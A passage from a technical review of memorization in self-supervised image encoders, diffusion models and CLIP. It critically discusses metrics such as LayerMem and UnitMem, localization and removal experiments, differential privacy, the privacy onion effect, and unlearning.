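Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches. They alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different patches, and fully connected layers, which process each patch separately. In a small transformer trained with MAE, each fully connected layer raised LayerMem by 0.011 to 0.023, while each attention layer raised it by at most 0.010. Researchers had already reported this pattern in language models. The difference may be partly due to size, since the fully connected layers in a standard transformer have about twice as many weights as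 the attention layers.

An increase in LayerMem does not prove that a layer stores anything, because the layer may only amplify a difference that arose earlier. Layers can also shrink such differences, as when a fully connected layer at the end of the ResNet9 lowered the score from 0.318 to 0.192. LayerMem also does not identify what causes memorization. For example, batch normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch, can change what other layers learn without storing the result itself. LayerMem attributes almost no memorization to it, but Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, found that supervised networks with batch normalization fitted outliers faster and were easier targets for membership inference.

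### UnitMem: single images or whole classes?

To look inside a layer, Wang and colleagues examined its units, meaning single neurons or, in convolutional networks, channels. They averaged each unit's activation, the strength of its response, over ten augmentations of each image. They then compared the image that activated the unit most with all the others:

UnitMem = (max − mean of the rest) / (max + mean of the rest).

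If a unit's activation is 9 for one image and averages 1 for the others, its UnitMem is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. UnitMem is 0 if all images activate the unit equally and 1 if only one image activates it. ClassMem applies the same formula to classes, comparing the class with the highest average activation to the others.

Units with high UnitMem appeared throughout the ResNet9, even in layer 1. They tended to respond most to images with high SSLMem scores. In the last layer, five of the most selective 10% of units responded most to the image with the highest SSLMem score, 0.891.

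The clearest contrast with supervised learning came from two ResNet9 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and matched for accuracy. In the SimCLR encoder, most units in every layer had higher UnitMem than ClassMem, meaning they responded more to single images than to classes. In the supervised network, the early layers responded slightly more to single images, but most units in the late layers responded more to classes. This fits the training objectives, since SimCLR has to distinguish each image from all the others, while a classifier can ignore differences within a class.

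UnitMem alone cannot establish this contrast. A unit that responds at 9 to all 100 images of one class and at 1 to the other 9,900 has a ClassMem of 0.80, but its UnitMem is still 0.79, because the other 99 members of the class barely raise the mean. Only a UnitMem score well above ClassMem suggests that a unit is responding to a single image. If both metrics use the same non-negative activations, ClassMem can exceed UnitMem by at most about 0.02 in this setting, so any larger gap in the late supervised layers must come from a difference in how the two were calculated. The published formulas do differ in that only UnitMem averages over augmentations.

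A more basic weakness is that UnitMem has no reference encoder. A unit may respond strongly to a bright orange image only because it detects orange, and would do so even if the image were not in the training set. SSLMem and LayerMem rule this out by comparing against an encoder trained without the image.

Wang and colleagues tested UnitMem by fine-tuning part of a trained encoder on a single image for 1,000 epochs. The targeted unit's score rose from 0.754 to 0.826, and a previously inactive unit's score rose from 0 to 0.011, while other units' scores did not change. UnitMem can therefore detect memorization that experimenters add deliberately. But the image came from the test set and already activated the first unit more than any other image did before fine-tuning, so an image that the encoder had never trained on could evidently produce a score of 0.754.

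The researchers also checked whether selective units were just detecting common features such as wheels. If so, UnitMem should fall when nearly all the images contain wheels, but some units still scored very high. This shows that those units respond to something particular to one image, but not that they learned it from that image. Calculating UnitMem separately on training images and on comparable unseen ones would help show whether they did.

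Later studies have nevertheless used UnitMem widely. *MultiMem* (2026) reports that the image encoder of AudioCLIP, a model trained on images, sound and text, resembles self-supervised encoders more than supervised ones. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) applies the score to image generators and finds that the location of high scores varies with the model's design. In one family, high scores moved from early to deeper blocks as the model added finer detail, while in another they were concentrated in the middle and later blocks.

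Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Captured by Captions* that SSLMem underestimates memorization in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, because it ignores the text. They report that CLIP's early units respond to classes and its later units to single images, and they liken the early units to those of supervised models. That comparison is puzzling because the localization paper found the class units in the late layers of supervised networks.

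### Is memorization local?

If a few units stored each memorized image, a developer could delete the image by switching those units off. Some evidence from supervised learning supports this idea. Maini and colleagues (2023), whose work the localization paper discusses, switched off units until a classifier's prediction changed, and had to switch off far fewer for mislabelled examples than for clean ones.

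The sharpest dispute concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In text-to-image models, a text embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt, guides each step. Some prompts make such a model reproduce a training image almost exactly. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for neurons that were unusually active under these prompts and disabled the ones that contributed to the copying.

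Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) showed in *Finding Dori* that disabling the neurons or removing the weights linked to memorized images mostly hid the images rather than erasing them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 originally reproduced 98% of the memorized images they tested. With the original prompts, it reproduced only 20% after they disabled the neurons that NeMo identified, and none after they removed the weights chosen by another method, Wanda. They then searched for other text embeddings that would produce the same images, and recovered 99% after NeMo and 72% after Wanda. The same search failed on images that the model had not memorized, and reproducing an arbitrary image took more than ten times as many steps, which suggests that the search was not simply building the images into the embeddings.

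They then tested locality directly. For one memorized image, they started the search from 100 random embeddings. All of the resulting embeddings produced the image, yet they remained far apart. Their activations differed about as much as those from prompts for 100 different images. The weights that Wanda selected also varied between embeddings, with an overlap below 60% in most layers. NeMo was more consistent, with an overlap above 80% in most layers, but this is partly because it selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which counted as perfect agreement. Removing ten times as many weights with Wanda eliminated the images but badly damaged the model's other output. Fine-tuning all the weights cut the recovery rate to 2% without lowering image quality.

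This is strong evidence against small, fixed storage sites in Stable Diffusion. Encoders may differ, since they do not generate images and no one can check them for hidden copies in the same way. The nearly even increases in LayerMem suggest that memorization is spread out in encoders too. High UnitMem scores are compatible with this, because an encoder may also store an image outside the unit that responds mainly to it. A direct test would be to switch off the units that respond most to an image and see whether the image's SSLMem score falls to zero.

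## Removing examples and limiting memorization: effects on accuracy and privacy

Memorization can leak training data, but Feldman's long-tail argument predicts that deleting the most memorized examples would lower a model's accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found a modest loss in supervised networks, and Wang and colleagues looked for the same loss in encoders trained without labels.

### Removing the most memorized images

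Wang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in half and trained an MAE encoder on each half. They used one encoder as a reference to score how strongly the other had memorized each of its 25,000 images, then removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorized images and retrained. This lowered linear probing accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 more than removing the same number of random images did. Feldman's theory concerns new data from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover the losses on CIFAR-100 and STL10.

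According to the paper's appendix, it is hard to trace a difference between two encoders to any one image when they share no training images. The scores used in this experiment are therefore noisy. But the noise probably shrank the gap, because it would make the "most memorized" group more like a random one.

The researchers then removed 10,000 or 20,000 images from an ImageNet training set and tested the encoders on harder tasks. In segmentation, a model labels every pixel. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. In depth estimation, the model predicts how far away each pixel is. For both tasks, they fine-tuned the whole encoder on new labelled data. In separate tests, they used linear probing on ImageNet and on collections of food and flower photographs.

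| Task | Nothing removed | 20,000 most memorized removed | 20,000 random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU, higher is better) | 45.4 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.311 | 0.302 |
| Linear probing, ImageNet | 68.2% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Linear probing, Food-101 | 59.0% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
| Linear probing, Flower102 | 60.1% | 51.5% | 55.3% |

The segmentation and depth results are weak evidence. Removing memorized images lowered mIoU by only 0.6 points more than removing random ones, and the paper reports no spread between runs for either task. It does report the spread for the ImageNet accuracy of the same fine-tuned encoders. In the segmentation experiment, that accuracy was 66.5% ± 1.0 after removing memorized images and 67.6% ± 0.8 after removing random ones, so the gap is about as large as the spread. The linear probing results are more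 convincing, with gaps of 3 to 4 points and spreads of about 1. Fine-tuning changes all of an encoder's weights, so it may make up for some of what the encoder would have learned from the removed images.

### Limiting memorization during training

Wang and colleagues also kept all the images and tried to make the encoder memorize them less. They added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) · ordinary training loss − λ · alignment loss.

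Training minimizes the total loss, so the minus sign pushes the encoder to keep an image's augmentations apart. As λ rose, both the memorization score and accuracy fell.

This does not show that accuracy fell because memorization fell. The penalty affects typical images as much as unusual ones, and classifying either kind requires good alignment. If crops of two different cars look alike, pulling each car's crops together also pulls the two cars together, so a one-layer classifier can more easily give them the same label. A penalty on alignment would therefore reduce accuracy even in an encoder that memorized nothing.

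Differential privacy has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues trained MAE encoders on CIFAR-10 with a version of DP-SGD:

| ε | SSLMem | Linear probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no privacy) | 0.307 | 69.4% |
| 20 | 0.182 | 54.2% |
| 8 | 0.107 | 33.7% |

(Elsewhere the paper reports 67.4% for what seems to be the same non-private encoder.) At ε = 8, the memorization score is close to the non-private encoder's score of 0.1 on images it was not trained on, so little measurable memorization remained. But the encoder also learned little overall, with only 33.7% accuracy on ten classes. Clipping and noise disrupt the learning of common patterns as well as rare ones. The method was also designed for very large batches, which average out much of the noise, and CIFAR-10 is too small for such batches. A larger dataset might have allowed the same privacy with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

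In the localization paper, Wang and colleagues found that private training lowered the average UnitMem score, but that some units still scored high at ε = 8. Those units may have memorized images, since ε = 8 is a loose privacy guarantee, or they may just detect an unusual colour or shape.

### Removing units and retraining layers

In the localization paper, Wang and colleagues also switched off 10% of the units in each layer of a ResNet9 encoder, which had an accuracy of 70.4% on CIFAR-10 when intact. Switching off the units with the highest UnitMem scores reduced accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 58.1% for randomly chosen units and 62.6% for the lowest-scoring units. The order was the same on two other datasets and when they switched off 20% of the units.

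These gaps are well beyond the 1.8-point spread between random choices, so UnitMem does identify units that matter for accuracy. But they may matter for reasons other than memorization. Low-scoring units respond much the same to every image and give a classifier little information, so removing them should lower accuracy only slightly. A selective unit is useful to the classifier whether it became selective by learning from one image or from thousands.

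Wang and colleagues also suggest using LayerMem to choose which layers to retrain when adapting an encoder to a new task. Developers often retrain only the last layers, but the researchers retrained those where LayerMem rose most. They adapted the CIFAR-10 encoder to STL10, where training a new classifier on the unchanged encoder gave 48.6% accuracy. Retraining layer 6, which had the largest increase in LayerMem, gave 53.0%, compared with 52.7% for layer 8, the last one, a difference well within the spread of about 0.9. Retraining layers 6 and 8 gave 56.7%, compared with 55.3% for layers 7 and 8.

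For retraining three layers, the paper compares layers 4, 6 and 8 (57.9%) with the last three (56.5%) and describes the first set as having the largest increases in memorization. However, its LayerMem table shows a slightly smaller increase in layer 4 (0.029) than in layer 7 (0.030). The set with layer 4 still did better, so it may simply help to retrain layers that are spread through the network.

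### Is memorization required?

Wang and colleagues conclude that encoders need memorization to do well on later tasks, but the removal experiments support only the narrower claim that the most memorized images are more useful than random ones. Removing unusual images takes more variety out of the training data than removing random ones, which usually have close substitutes among the images that remain. SSLMem is high for exactly the images that lack substitutes, so the experiments can't separate the value of having such an image from the value of memorizing it. The encoder could also still memorize the images that remained.

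Some memorized examples are harmful. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang and colleagues measured memorization in CLIP with CLIPMem, a score that covers captions as well as images. For each image-caption pair, they took the similarity between the model's representations of the image and the caption, then subtracted the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. CLIPMem is this value for a model trained on the pair minus the value for a model trained without it. When the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 pairs, those pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs. One of the most memorized pairs in the original data had the caption "I am unable to see an image above".

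They then removed the most memorized pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and retrained. Removing the first 100 or so raised accuracy sharply compared with removing random pairs. Removing memorized pairs became worse than removing random ones only somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs. With 75,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection gathered from the web, this point came between 1,600 and 3,200. This is likely because the top of the ranking consists largely of pairs with wrong captions, which harm training, while useful rare examples come further down.

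Whether removing memorized images raises accuracy seems to depend more on the amount of bad data than on the type of model. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 200 CIFAR-10 images false labels and trained an ordinary supervised network. Removing the most memorized images raised accuracy, as it had with CLIP, and accuracy peaked when about 200 were removed. The paper nevertheless presents the gain as a difference between CLIP and other kinds of training.

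Two changes to CLIP's training also lowered memorization and raised accuracy together:

| Training on COCO | CLIPMem | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per image | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five captions per image, used equally often | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| One caption, with a little noise added to its representation | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| One caption, with heavy noise | 0.504 | 51.9% |

The gains in accuracy are about twice the spread between runs, but memorization fell by only 3 to 5%. More varied captions probably improve a model for reasons unrelated to memorization. Still, these results contradict any general rule that less memorization means lower accuracy. With heavy noise, the model also memorized more and did much worse.

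### What the theory says

Theorists have reached results that sound contradictory, partly because they define memorization differently. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) measure memorization as the bits of information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the source they came from. In their simplest problem, a learner sees n examples from a cluster of points with d coordinates and must tell new members of the cluster from background points. They prove that any reasonably accurate learner must memorize at least on the order of d/n bits. Ignoring constants, if d = 10,000, that is 10,000 bits when n = 1 and 100 bits when n = 100.

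The proof relies on two members of a cluster having little in common. A learner's only information about a new point comes from its training examples, and most of the detail in those examples is irrelevant to that point. If only a fraction ρ of the stored information applies to the new point, the learner must store about 1/ρ bits to have one useful bit. With more examples, it can average out the irrelevant detail. Simple algorithms come close to the d/n limit as long as n is at most about √d, so the learner does need to store irrelevant detail, but less of it as similar examples accumulate. In another problem from the paper, each extra example cuts the required storage to about a quarter.

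Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. They respond to Attias and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that, for a class of simple optimization problems, any accurate learner has some source of data on which an attacker can identify a large share of the training examples from the finished model. Sefidgaran and colleagues randomly compress any learner's output to a much shorter list of numbers, add noise, and expand it again. An attacker given the result cannot identify a fixed share of the training examples without wrongly flagging unseen examples about as often.

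The new model has nearly the same "generalization error", meaning the gap between performance on training data and on new data. A model that ignores its training data also has a small gap, so keeping the gap nearly the same does not ensure accurate predictions. Sefidgaran and colleagues also point out that the earlier theorem covers only models up to a certain size and that their compressed models can exceed it, so both theorems can be true.

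Neither result settles whether large neural networks must memorize, but together with the experiments, they make it too strong to say that memorization is required in general. A learner has to memorize when it has few examples of a kind and must still get that kind right. Collecting more examples of that kind reduces the need to memorize, and memorizing a wrong caption can make the model worse.

### The Privacy Onion Effect

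A developer might accept some loss of accuracy in return for privacy. Attacks succeed mainly on a small number of outliers, so *The Privacy Onion Effect* tested whether removing them makes the rest of the dataset much safer. Using CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small models, each on a random half of the data, and measured how exposed each image was to the LiRA attack. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 images, trained new models on the rest, and repeated the attack.

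At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of members. After the researchers removed the 5,000 exposed images and retrained the models, it identified 0.6% of the other 45,000. If removal had changed nothing else, the expected rate would have been 0.1%, which was the attack's rate on those 45,000 images with the original models. The onion effect is named for this newly exposed layer of images.

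Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noisy measurements.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores and agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Limited capacity.** Removing outliers might free up room in the model to memorize others. If so, new outliers should fill that room, but adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels did not protect the remaining images.
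- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 near-identical images.
- **Removing too many at once.** Removing 100 images at a time, with a new attack after each round, gave almost the same result.

Their explanation is that similar outliers lower one another's memorization scores. Suppose a training set contains two photographs of buses half buried in snow. The model can learn most of the same things from either one, so removing one changes little, and both have low scores. Once one is removed, the other is the only example of its kind, and its score rises.

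To test this, Carlini and colleagues looked for the images that protected a given target. They measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. For the ten images that became most exposed (excluding those with duplicates), removing all 5,000 outliers raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing 25 well-chosen images for each target produced more than half of that increase. For ten random targets, the same procedure raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42. The protection is therefore local, which also explains why unrelated CIFAR-100 images did not provide it.

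### When one person's deletion exposes another

Privacy laws in some places let people withdraw their data. Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of such data from a trained model, ideally with the same result as retraining without it. Even perfect unlearning can harm someone else because of the onion effect. If two people have similar, unusual records and one person's is deleted, the other person becomes easier to identify.

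An attacker could make a target more vulnerable by arranging for the deletion of the examples that protect it. For ten images that were almost perfectly safe at first, removing 25 chosen images raised the average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14, and for some targets to as much as 0.22. This is a modest increase, and the attacker would need to know which examples to delete and be able to get them deleted. Ordinary deletion requests would rarely remove the right examples. But people with unusual data may be the most likely to request deletion, and their records are the ones that protect similar records.

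Removing people's data still helps them, since a model that never trained on their data can't expose them as part of its training set. Removal also cut the attack's overall success by more than half. But it doesn't work as a way to protect everyone else, and a privacy test done before a deletion may be out of date afterwards. Adding copies of a vulnerable record doesn't help its owner either, because an attacker can distinguish two copies from none more easily than one copy from none.

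Deleting a text from the training data may also fail to stop a model from producing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, including Papernot, tested this by retraining language models from scratch. They first collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, about 150,000 of them for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete up to about 40% of them.

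Near-copies in the training data explain most of this result. The passages include genealogy pages that differ only in the surname, and Liu and colleagues found a close variant in the training data for every surviving passage whose origin they checked. Even when they deleted all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, which removed about 31% of the training data, the new model still completed roughly 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 paper that repeats the test on OLMo 2 1B, likewise reports that many of the passages its model could complete were software licences and other standard text.

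Under the leave-one-out definition, a model has not memorized a passage if it can complete the passage without having trained on it. For someone who wants a private letter deleted, the practical danger is that the training data may also contain someone's reply quoting the letter, or a slightly edited copy from another website. A developer who removes only the exact text may comply with the request and still have a model that reproduces the letter.
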